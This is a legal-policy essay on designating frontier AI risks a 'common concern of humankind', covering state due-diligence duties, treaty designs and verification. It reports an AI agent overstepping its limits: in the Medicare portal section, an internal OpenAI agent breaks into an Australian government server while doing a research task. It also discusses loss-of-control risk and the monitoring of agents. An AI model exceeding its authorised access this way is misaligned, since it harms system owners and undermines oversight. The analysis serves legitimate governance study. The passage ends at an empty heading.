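Private companies build most frontier models. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to companies participating directly, and often oppose it. It quotes the General Assembly as only encouraging the private sector "to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws". This is a practical problem for regulators but a weak objection to declaring frontier AI a common concern. Private companies also run coal mines and power stations, and the International Court of Justice has held that states must regulate them.

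The leading companies are mainly in the United States and China, as Türk pointed out. Nearly every government controls part of the climate problem, but two governments could regulate most of frontier AI. In this respect AI is more like the CFC industry, except that no harmless substitute for a highly capable model is in sight. With so few producers, one government's refusal to cooperate also matters more. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", although he added that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs watching.

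A more serious difference is that AI's dangerous abilities are often also its useful ones. A state can replace a coal plant with wind turbines and keep the electricity without the plant's carbon dioxide emissions. A model that finds weaknesses in software, however, helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them. Safeguards can restrict who uses the ability and for what, but a state that removed it entirely would lose the benefit too.

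National security is probably the biggest obstacle. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, although it licenses some sales. According to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated an earlier AI dialogue somewhat like its past climate dialogues, as one way to stabilise the wider relationship, while Washington treated it as a national security matter, with the National Security Council as one of the two bodies in charge. An American official might therefore hear "common concern of humankind" as a Chinese way of framing the subject.

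Secrecy makes this worse, because governments can estimate a rival's emissions from fuel statistics and satellite measurements but have a much harder time finding out what its laboratories are training. One Chinese expert whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work on clearly shared risks. That advice fits designating a few severe dangers better than designating AI in general.

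Finally, AI's risks are more disputed than global warming. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) answers this with the precautionary principle, under which states must act on potentially severe risks to health even without conclusive evidence of how likely they are. A designation does not depend on whether existing law actually requires this. States need only agree that the risk deserves everyone's attention, which is a much lower standard than proof that harm will occur.

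These differences mainly weaken the analogy as a forecast of how states will behave. They don't show that a pandemic or an uncontrolled system would concern all states any less than a warmer climate does. A designation can be quick, as it was for the climate in 1988, but quantified limits on emissions took another nineteen years, and supporters of AI controls are unlikely to accept such a delay. Leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, but wrote that the urgency "requires practical solutions".

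### What states would designate

A declaration that AI is a common concern of humankind would be too broad, because it would cover film recommendations and spelling checkers as well as systems that could help make a weapon. States could instead designate frontier models, the computing power they use, their benefits or their risks.

Designating models would require defining them. According to the GCSP article, rough agreement is forming on models that take at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train and have abilities well beyond earlier ones. The computation threshold would go out of date quickly. If better methods cut the computation needed by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the threshold but just as dangerous. A technical body can revise such a number regularly, but a preamble is meant to last for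 decades.

Computing power is easier to count because the most advanced chips come from a small number of factories and are housed in large data centres. But the chips are not dangerous in themselves, and most of their uses are harmless. States would also interpret a common concern designation differently. One government might take it to mean that everyone may ask what a data centre is for, and another that everyone should have access to the chips.

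Frontier AI models and chips have owners and are mostly on national territory. Calling them a common concern would not make them global commons like the atmosphere, so the Court's reasoning about customary climate duties would be hard to extend to them. A state that wanted to object to another's conduct would have a stronger case under a treaty.

Many developing countries care most about the benefits of AI. EconoTimes reports that, in the debate on the Russian draft, Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting its rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second global dialogue. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman also emphasised benefits in May 2026, saying that AI should contribute to the "common welfare of the international community", according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on intergovernmental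 dialogue on AI* (2026).

Common heritage suits such claims better than common concern does, because it usually entitles every state to a share of the benefits, including states that could not produce them. Treating frontier models as heritage is also defensible, because developers trained them on the writing of billions of people. But states applied common heritage to the seabed before anyone was mining it commercially, whereas companies already own the leading models and have spent vast sums on them. A heritage regime would have to take ownership from these companies or impose a very large levy, and the United States stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention over much smaller demands.

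Common heritage is also a poor way to control danger. A state with a share in a model that could help design a pathogen has an interest in using it, and giving every state equal access would create more places from which someone could steal or misuse it. The government of a country that might suffer a resulting pandemic needs a right to ask how another state supervises its developers, and to object if the supervision is inadequate. Common concern supports such claims while leaving the model with the developer and its home state.

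The risks are therefore the best thing to designate. This would also follow the climate convention, whose parties designated climate change and its adverse effects rather than coal or the atmosphere. The designation could read "severe harm across borders from the misuse of frontier AI or the loss of control over it". It would cover biological weapons, the worst cyberattacks and runaway systems, but not job losses or everyday software. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, one of several treaty proposals, makes a similar distinction. Its suggested protocol on global safety and security risks would apply common safety standards to higher-risk systems and leave low-risk AI without internationally coordinated regulation.

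A designation limited to risks would appeal mainly to countries that already have the technology or expect to get it soon. Others might suspect that it was a pretext for keeping advanced models from them, and they have enough votes in the General Assembly to prevent consensus. In 1992 developing countries accepted common concern in treaties that also promised them money and technology. They would probably ask for a similar bargain on AI, beginning with access to the models.

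## What international law already requires of states over frontier AI

Designating frontier AI a common concern of humankind would add little if existing law already gave states what they wanted from the designation. No rule of customary law is specific to AI, but several general rules apply to anything that happens on a state's territory, including training a model. The most useful is the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm.

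### The duty to prevent harm

The duty goes back to a dispute over a smelter in Canada whose fumes damaged property in the United States. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The International Court of Justice stated a broader rule in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

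In its 2025 opinion, the Court says the duty applies once there is a risk of significant harm. States must weigh the probability and severity of the harm together, and the standard of care rises with both. A 1% chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic could therefore require more care than a 50% chance that it helps with petty fraud.

The duty requires due diligence, which the Court explains in paragraphs 280 to 300. The Court was writing about greenhouse gases, so the last column below is only a suggestion of what each element might mean for AI.

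| Element | What the Court requires | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (281–282) | Laws, procedures and enforcement that cover public and private operators | Binding safety rules for developers, with inspections and penalties |
| Information and technology (283–286) | Actively seek scientific information; use readily available technology | Government testing of models; monitoring of agents that can reach the internet |
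| Standards (287–288) | Take account of current standards, including non-binding ones | Recognised methods for testing and securing models |
| Capabilities (290–292) | More from states with greater means | More from the United States and China than from states with few experts |
| Precaution (293–294) | Do not ignore plausible signs of risk because the science is uncertain | Act on worrying test results before anyone is hurt |
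| Risk assessment (295–298) | Assess particularly significant activities in advance | Evaluate a model before release, and before tests that could affect outsiders |
| Notification and consultation (299) | Inform and consult other states where this is necessary to prevent significant harm | Warn a government whose systems a model may attack |

Regulation would probably be the most demanding element for AI, because a government could not satisfy it by relying on companies' promises. Risk assessment leaves states more freedom, because each decides what an assessment must contain, but they must carry it out with due diligence, so a token test would not be enough. Under paragraph 300, courts must decide objectively whether a risk exists and what diligence requires, so a government cannot defend itself by saying it honestly saw no danger.

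### Harm that is not environmental

The Corfu Channel case was about mines, so states owe each other some duty to prevent harm arising in their territory even outside environmental law. But the Court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines. Environmental law also requires a state to look for risks before it authorises an activity. The difference matters for AI because a government often learns what a model has done only after the company does, if it learns at all.

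The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities come closest to extending the stricter duty. They cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, but only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". An epidemic is physical harm, although a model would contribute to one only through a terrorist's decision. An attack that cut off a hospital's electricity might also qualify, but copying files from a government server would not.

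States have discussed the question most fully for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory" to be used for unlawful cyber operations. The group called this a voluntary norm, and governments have since disagreed about whether international law also requires it. France, the Netherlands, Finland, Germany, Japan and the African Union, in its 2024 common position, say it does. Israel and New Zealand said in 2020, and the United Kingdom in 2021, that they were not convinced that state practice had established a binding rule.

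Even the supporters mostly mean a duty to stop an operation the state knows about. The Dutch government adds that the consequences must be sufficiently serious, though they need not be physical. On this view, a state that learns that an AI agent on its territory is attacking foreign hospitals must take reasonable steps to stop it. There is much less support for a duty to test or license models in advance to prevent non-physical harm.

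The law on biological weapons is firmer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges all states to have effective laws against terrorists acquiring them. Neither text mentions AI, but a government that knowingly let a company sell a model that guided customers through making a pathogen would find it very hard to show that it had complied.

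### The argument from precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article by three law professors in Hong Kong, argues that existing law already obliges states to act against the worst danger of all. Its argument has roughly five steps:

1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the probability is above zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay.
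3. The principle now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk to humanity.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The evidence for the risk is weaker than the article suggests. The article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and says "these respondents" put the odds of extinction at 10% or more. But the respondents were asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. The 10% figure seems to come from a separate survey, with different respondents, cited in the same footnote.

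A probability above zero is also too low a threshold. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected loss among 8 billion people would be eight lives. At 1%, it would be 80 million. The law can hardly treat these cases alike, even if nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. The Court's test in paragraph 294, "plausible indications of potential risks", is more sensible, and the risk from AI probably meets it.

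The claim about the precautionary principle goes further than the courts have. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary international law. In 2025 the International Court of Justice called it an "approach or principle" that guides states, "where applicable", in deciding how much care the duty to prevent environmental harm requires. On that reading, precaution makes an existing duty stricter but doesn't create one, so a supporter of the claim would first have to show that the duty to prevent harm covers AI.

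Extending precaution to every existential risk is the least secure step. The usual formula, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, refers to "environmental degradation" and to cost-effective measures. WTO rules on food safety offer some precedent in public health, since they let states restrict a product provisionally when the science is incomplete, but they don't require states to do so. The best argument for the extension is that it would be odd if the law demanded precaution over a polluted river and not over human survival. However, this is an argument about what the law should be, and states would still have to accept it.

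The argument from the right to life is much stronger. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people, because the authorities had known of the danger and done too little about it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says that states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. These duties apply to new dangers without a new treaty, as they did to heatwaves in KlimaSeniorinnen.

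Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must also control companies whose activities directly and foreseeably threaten lives abroad, but the United States rejects such a wide reading of the covenant. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. An argument based on the covenant is therefore stronger for duties the United States owes Americans than for duties either country owes people in Australia or Zambia.

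If all five steps hold, states have a duty to take reasonable regulatory action, but a government could say that it had done so by requiring companies to publish a safety plan. Sceptics conclude that these rules are too general to decide anything about AI, or belong to other fields. They can also turn some of the article's evidence against it. According to the article, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024, and the EU's AI Act does not directly confront extinction. The article presents this as a gap for international law to fill, but these facts could equally be evidence that governments don't believe they have a duty to regulate the risk.

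State practice has since changed a little. The code of practice that the European Commission published under the AI Act in July 2025 includes loss of control among the risks developers should assess. A government that completely ignored a well-documented danger to life would seem to breach its existing duties, but one that regulated the danger weakly probably would not.

### The Council of Europe's convention

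The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on 17 May 2024. According to the treaty's explanatory report, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the drafters wrote its principles "at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly.

Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other suitable means.

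The exemptions cover much of what makes frontier AI dangerous. States may exempt national security activities, and the convention leaves out national defence entirely. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train a very dangerous model without coming under the convention until it ran such tests.

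The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. None had ratified it by the middle of 2025, and it is uncertain whether five have since. Until it enters into force, no state has to carry out the duties it contains. Even in force, it would give no state a right to go to court, because it leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method that the parties choose.

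### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria.

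Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent found a way to send instructions to the server through its public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent also viewed credentials, but OpenAI told the Australian agency that it had found no evidence of this.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

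The break-in itself is almost certainly not attributable to the United States. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that exercise governmental powers, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In Nicaragua v. United States, the Court required control over the particular operation, so general support was not enough. OpenAI is a private company that was testing its own model, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an American agency directed the test. If one had, Australia could have argued that the United States violated Australian sovereignty.

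Australia would instead have to show that the American government failed to exercise due diligence. Australia's own legal position, held since 2017, would make this difficult. It says that a state "should" take reasonable steps against an unlawful cyber operation if it knows about the operation and can stop it. There is no sign that the American government knew about this operation while it was happening, and it was over by the time OpenAI noticed the breach.

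Under the stricter environmental standard, Australia would have a better case. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in the United States, but Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that nobody has tested how the law applies when an AI agent acts on its own. Ryan Calo, a law professor, thinks a criminal case would require at least recklessness. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but a loss of control qualifies only if someone dies or is injured, so the law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach.

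OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time when testing them during training. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let it alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. A regulator could presumably have required this precaution earlier.

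The United States could reply that in June it had little reason to expect such a break-in. The danger became widely known only in July, when the AI platform Hugging Face was attacked. That defence gets weaker with every incident, since the Court says that new knowledge can raise the standard of care. Calo similarly argues that later defendants in US lawsuits will find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen an attack.

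The harm was probably not significant. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Under the Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles, significant harm must be more than "detectable" but need not be serious. It must still involve a real detrimental effect, and the clearest one here was the cost of investigating.

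Australia could argue that a court should consider the risk as well as the result, so that the relevant activity is the testing of powerful agents with internet access rather than a single visit to an old server. This argument is reasonable because the Court told states to consider the cumulative effects of activities that may be harmless individually. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The argument still depends on extending an environmental rule to harm that is mostly not physical.

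If Australia proved that the United States had broken international law, it could ask for assurances that the United States would regulate such tests, a formal acknowledgement of the wrong, and compensation for the investigation. A tribunal might reduce the compensation because Australia had contributed to the damage. The portal was an outdated system, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. In practice Australia could only protest, because the United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of any court that could hear the claim.

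The Australian government dealt mainly with the company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon apologised at the inquiry. Australia could not have expected as much from the US government, but a company's apology does not settle any claim against its home state.

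Australian law was not much help either. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent can't legally have intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company had them. The agent broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including compulsory incident reporting and a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by AI. Due diligence avoids the problem of intent because it concerns what the state failed to do. International law suits the case better than Australian criminal law did in this respect, although no court could apply it.

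### Gaps that a designation might fill

The customary duty to cooperate covers the environment, and no equivalent exists for AI. No rule written for such incidents required Australia or the United States to share what it knew about the breach. Designating AI a common concern of humankind would make it harder for a government to claim that its laboratories are a domestic matter. Judging by climate change, though, the designation would support a duty to cooperate that states had accepted in some other way, but would probably not create one.

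Existing law also leaves gaps in standing. Australia could bring a claim over its own server, but New Zealand could not, and no state could bring one over the whole series of incidents. This matters most for extinction, which would leave no injured state to bring a claim, so states equally exposed to the risk need a right to object beforehand. The Court's reasoning about the atmosphere is hard to extend to privately owned models, so a treaty calling the risks of AI a common concern would help more here than the similar declaration did for climate.

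The largest gap is the lack of an agreed standard of care. A court can't easily say that a government should have made OpenAI report the breach within three days when no rule sets a deadline. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary disclosures. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI later said, about a different incident, that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour by its models.

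If several governments adopted the same deadline, even a non-binding one, a court could treat it as a current standard under paragraph 287. The same is true of rules on testing agents or keeping them off the internet. Governments could agree on these rules without declaring anything a common concern, and the declaration alone would not give a court a specific deadline to apply.

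## How an AI treaty could give the designation more force

A treaty could supply the deadlines and testing standards that a declaration alone lacks. The designation's effect would then depend on where in the treaty states put the phrase, which duties they attached to it and who could enforce those duties.

### Four designs

| Design | Who is bound | To what | Who may complain | What follows a breach |
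|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly declaration | No state | Nothing new, though it may help a treaty or custom to form | Any state, politically | Criticism |
| Framework convention with the phrase in its preamble | Parties | General duties to take measures, cooperate and report; later protocols add detail | Probably any party, for duties that protect the common interest | Protest, talks or conciliation; a court only if both sides consent |
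| Treaty with defined duties and the phrase in an article | Parties | Specific duties, such as licensing tests and reporting incidents within days | Any party, if the treaty says so | A clear claim to end the breach, but still no court without consent |
| The same treaty with enforcement | Parties; non-parties owe nothing but lose trade | The same duties, plus inspections | Any party, including before a court | Inspection, a binding judgment and loss of rights under the treaty |

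The enforcement in the last row works only if parties cannot opt out. The Genocide Convention lets any party take another to the International Court of Justice, but the United States and China both joined with reservations to that clause. In 1999 the Court dismissed Yugoslavia's case against the United States because of the American reservation. An AI treaty with compulsory dispute settlement would have to forbid such reservations, and some states would probably refuse to join as a result.

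The parties to an AI treaty can't impose duties on other states, but they can agree not to sell them advanced chips, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-parties.

### Two sample clauses and one breach

Both clauses below are illustrations, and no state has proposed them. The framework convention might have this recital:

> *Acknowledging* that the risk of severe harm across borders from the misuse of frontier AI, or from the loss of control over it, is a common concern of humankind,

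The treaty with defined duties might have this article:

> 1. The risk of severe cross-border harm from misuse of frontier AI, or from loss of control over it, is a common concern of humankind. To reduce this risk, each Party shall:
>    (a) require a licence, conditional on real-time monitoring, for any test of a frontier AI agent that can reach outside networks;
>    (b) notify every affected Party within 72 hours of learning that such an agent has entered a computer system without permission.
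> 2. Each Party owes these duties to all other Parties. Any Party, whether or not it has suffered damage, may invoke another Party's responsibility for a breach.

Suppose State A lets a company test an agent with internet access and no monitoring. The agent breaks into the control system of a waterworks in State B and stops two pumps. State A's regulator finds out four days later but waits another 80 days to tell State B. State C, whose systems the agent never touched, complains.

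Under the framework convention, State C would need an article to rely on. Assume the convention requires parties to "take appropriate measures" against these risks and to cooperate in good faith. State A replies that its voluntary code for developers is an appropriate measure. The recital helps State C a little, because State A can hardly claim that the matter concerns only itself and State B. But State C must still show which measures would have been appropriate, and the parties never agreed on any. It must also argue that two stopped pumps involve a risk of severe harm.

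State C's better argument is that the 80 days of silence are very hard to reconcile with good-faith cooperation. A court could probably find a breach on that point, though it would struggle to say exactly when the silence became unlawful.

Under the sample article, State C needs only a licence register and two dates to prove a breach. The register shows that State A never licensed the test. The regulator learned of the break-in on day 4, so the notice was due by day 7, but it arrived on day 84. Neither the size of the damage nor State A's opinion of its own code matters. State C may demand that State A stop unlicensed tests and give assurances for the future. State B may demand the same and also claim compensation for the pumps.

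The result would be the same without the article's first sentence. The 72-hour limit establishes the breach and paragraph 2 gives State C its standing, so the words "common concern" only explain why the parties agreed to both. They might matter if a term were unclear, for example if the agent had entered a system in space or on the high seas and the parties disagreed about who was "affected".

Under either text, State A could still refuse to appear before any court. The enforcement design would let State C sue without further consent, and inspectors could check whether other unmonitored tests were under way.

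### Two paths to duties owed to all

Without paragraph 2, State C would have to show that State A owed its duties to every state or every treaty party, as the Court found for climate duties. The Court based that finding on all states' common interest in the global commons for duties under customary law, and on common concern and the treaties' purpose for duties under the climate treaties.

The reasoning on customary law probably doesn't extend to AI, because a company's model on a company's servers is neither part of the environment nor a commons. The closest debate is about cyberspace. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen notes that many writers already want to treat cyberspace as a man-made digital commons. He thinks the law would change significantly if this gave every state a right to object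 to cyber harm, and he is wary of that change. He also writes that any state could then claim reparation. This slightly overstates the danger, because the International Court of Justice lets states that suffered no damage claim reparation only on behalf of others.

Even for the climate, the Court had little authority for this step. Priya Urs, who has written widely on duties owed to all, finds it striking that the Court cited only a commentary by the International Law Commission. According to a critique from the NUS Centre for International Law, the Commission's members had disagreed in 2018 about whether the duty to protect the atmosphere is owed to all. A court asked to extend the reasoning to privately owned software would have very little authority to rely on.

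A claimant could try to avoid relying on the commons by using the Court's two older tests, which are the importance of the right and whether the duty makes sense between only two states. A duty to prevent human extinction would pass both, since no single state would be the victim. A duty not to let AI agents break into foreign waterworks would probably fail the second, because State B is an obvious claimant. The argument also assumes that a customary duty to prevent such harm already exists, which is doubtful when the harm isn't environmental. The Commission has put the question of how to identify duties owed to all on its long-term programme, so clearer criteria may come, though probably not soon.

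In a treaty, by contrast, the parties can create both the duty and the common interest in it. An AI treaty could borrow the climate treaties' recital on common concern, but a recital that a breach endangers everyone would probably work just as well.

The treaty would also need substantive duties. The Court held that any party may enforce the "main mitigation obligations" of the climate treaties, which applies only if a treaty has such obligations. If an AI convention's only firm duty was an annual report, State C could complain about a late report but not about unmonitored agents. The parties should also list the duties they owe to all, as paragraph 2 of the sample article does, to avoid the uncertainty that Jackson and Paddeu found in the climate opinion.

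If a party breached certain duties, every other party would have a claim even if the treaty never mentioned common concern. Suppose the parties capped the size of training runs and one of them secretly trained a far larger model. Like secret rearmament under a disarmament treaty, this could radically change the position of all the others. Each of them would then count as an injured state and could claim reparation for its own losses and take countermeasures. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas) distinguishes interdependent treaties like this one from framework conventions, whose duties apply whatever the other parties do. The designation is therefore most useful for duties whose breach injures only one country or no country in particular, such as a duty to monitor a test.

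### What existing proposals contain

Two of the best-known draft AI treaties don't use the phrase "common concern". One, from 2023, would cap compute. The other would ban superintelligence and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

| Proposal | What it designates | What it requires | How it enforces this |
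|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | An AI disaster as a catastrophe for "all humankind" | No models above 10²⁴ operations; regulation above 10²¹ | Reports to the UN Security Council; talks on a future agency |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | Severe risks from general-purpose AI | Audits above a computing threshold | AI safety institutes that can pause development |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Superintelligence as a threat to all parties | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval from 10²²; monitored chips; limits on research | Inspections, sanctions, a chip embargo on non-parties, and force |
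| Hybrid framework convention | A wide range of AI issues | Specific duties where states already agree, general ones elsewhere | Early verification and conditions on market access |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty with very strict duties but weak enforcement. Parties would have to prohibit both civilian and military systems above the cap, and ban human-level AI whatever its size. But they would settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, so a violator could refuse to go to court. They would have to report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, where the home states of the leading developers have vetoes. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification, so two states with no AI industry could bring it into force without affecting any large model.

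Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and governance. However, the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a researcher, Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be of little help to a novice doing laboratory work.

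A pause order would therefore often rest on ambiguous results, so the treaty would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe, a government that lets them continue without that evidence is in breach, whereas the same government can wait if regulators must show that the model is dangerous. This choice would probably affect the outcome of a dispute more than any recital.

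The most detailed draft is MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a facility that an international agency monitors. Parties would have 120 days to find and register these chips. Article XII, an operative provision, comes close to a designation by recognising that the development of superintelligence "anywhere on earth, would be a threat to all Parties".

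The draft uses this common threat to justify much more than standing. It would allow a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project, as a last resort, to sabotage it or bomb the data centre, even in a state that never joined. The article relies on the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as one. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so the parties could not authorise such an attack by agreement. A state outside the treaty would have good reason to call an attack on its territory aggression.

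Disputes under the draft go to a 15-member political council instead of a court. The council would include the five permanent members of the Security Council, but no member would have a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI version, starts the council with only the United States and China. That is more realistic about power, but it would make the two states with the most advanced developers the judges of their own compliance.

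MIRI's draft and Miotti's both set their main limit at 10²⁴ operations, but they count operations at different levels of precision, so a run just under one limit could exceed the other. The limit is very low. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The duties are precise enough for any party to identify a breach, but the leading states would have to stop work their companies already do.

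Villalobos and Maas expect that without a broad agreement, the United States and its allies could make one treaty on model safety while China and developing countries made another on sharing benefits. A framework convention could bring both groups together, because states accept vague duties more readily. It would also let states wait for better evidence before settling the details, which is useful because nobody can foresee AI's effects.

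They also acknowledge arguments against a framework convention. States may treat a vague minimum as all they need to do, and the convention may become an "empty institution" that holds meetings and changes nothing. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate as well. The biodiversity convention's Cartagena and Nagoya protocols entered into force ten and twenty-one years after the convention.

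The proposed solution is a hybrid convention, in which states would write detailed duties on the points they agree on and leave the rest to protocols, with a list of topics and perhaps deadlines for negotiating them. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste similarly set detailed rules on transport and left liability to a later protocol. For AI, the convention could include the sample article on licences and notification from the start, while a computing limit could be left to a protocol. This seems the most promising of the four proposals, provided that the detailed part includes at least one important duty.

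### What arms control teaches about verification

State C's right to complain is of little use if it never learns of the breach. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which helped to launch it, ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

Nuclear arms control worked better when it limited things that were large and easy to count. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side could count most of the other's missile silos and bombers by satellite, and earlier agreements already barred them from interfering with each other's satellites. MIRI's draft includes a similar rule against interference.

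Like missiles, AI chips are hard to hide in large numbers, because a frontier model needs thousands of them and the data centres that house them use a great deal of power. But a satellite can't show whether the chips are running a chatbot or training a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to look inside. MIRI's draft suggests cameras, power measurements and rerunning a sample of the declared work at the agency's own facility to see whether the results match. The more closely inspectors look, the more military and commercial secrets they might learn, so governments will resist the most effective methods.

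*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on evading detection. It proposes that verification should make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a run that would take three months in the open would take more than 25 years in secret. Verification could meet this standard without finding every hidden chip.

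Who can start an inspection also matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one party can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No party made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years, probably because an accusation damages diplomatic relations and might turn out to be wrong. MIRI's draft requires access within 24 hours and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, but a majority of the council must first approve each one. That would make inspections even harder to start than they are under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Verification would have to rely mostly on routine monitoring of declared data centres.

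Arms control treaties also usually let a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea invoked such a clause when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Miotti's treaty has the same clause and requires six months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state that wants to leave in order to race would very likely refuse, but the others would have a year's warning and a clear breach to respond to.

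The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows why a neutral finding of fact is useful. The United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and no independent body could decide between them. The United States withdrew in 2019. An AI treaty would face the same problem sooner, since evidence about a training run is much easier to hide or dispute than evidence about a missile.

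### The main objections

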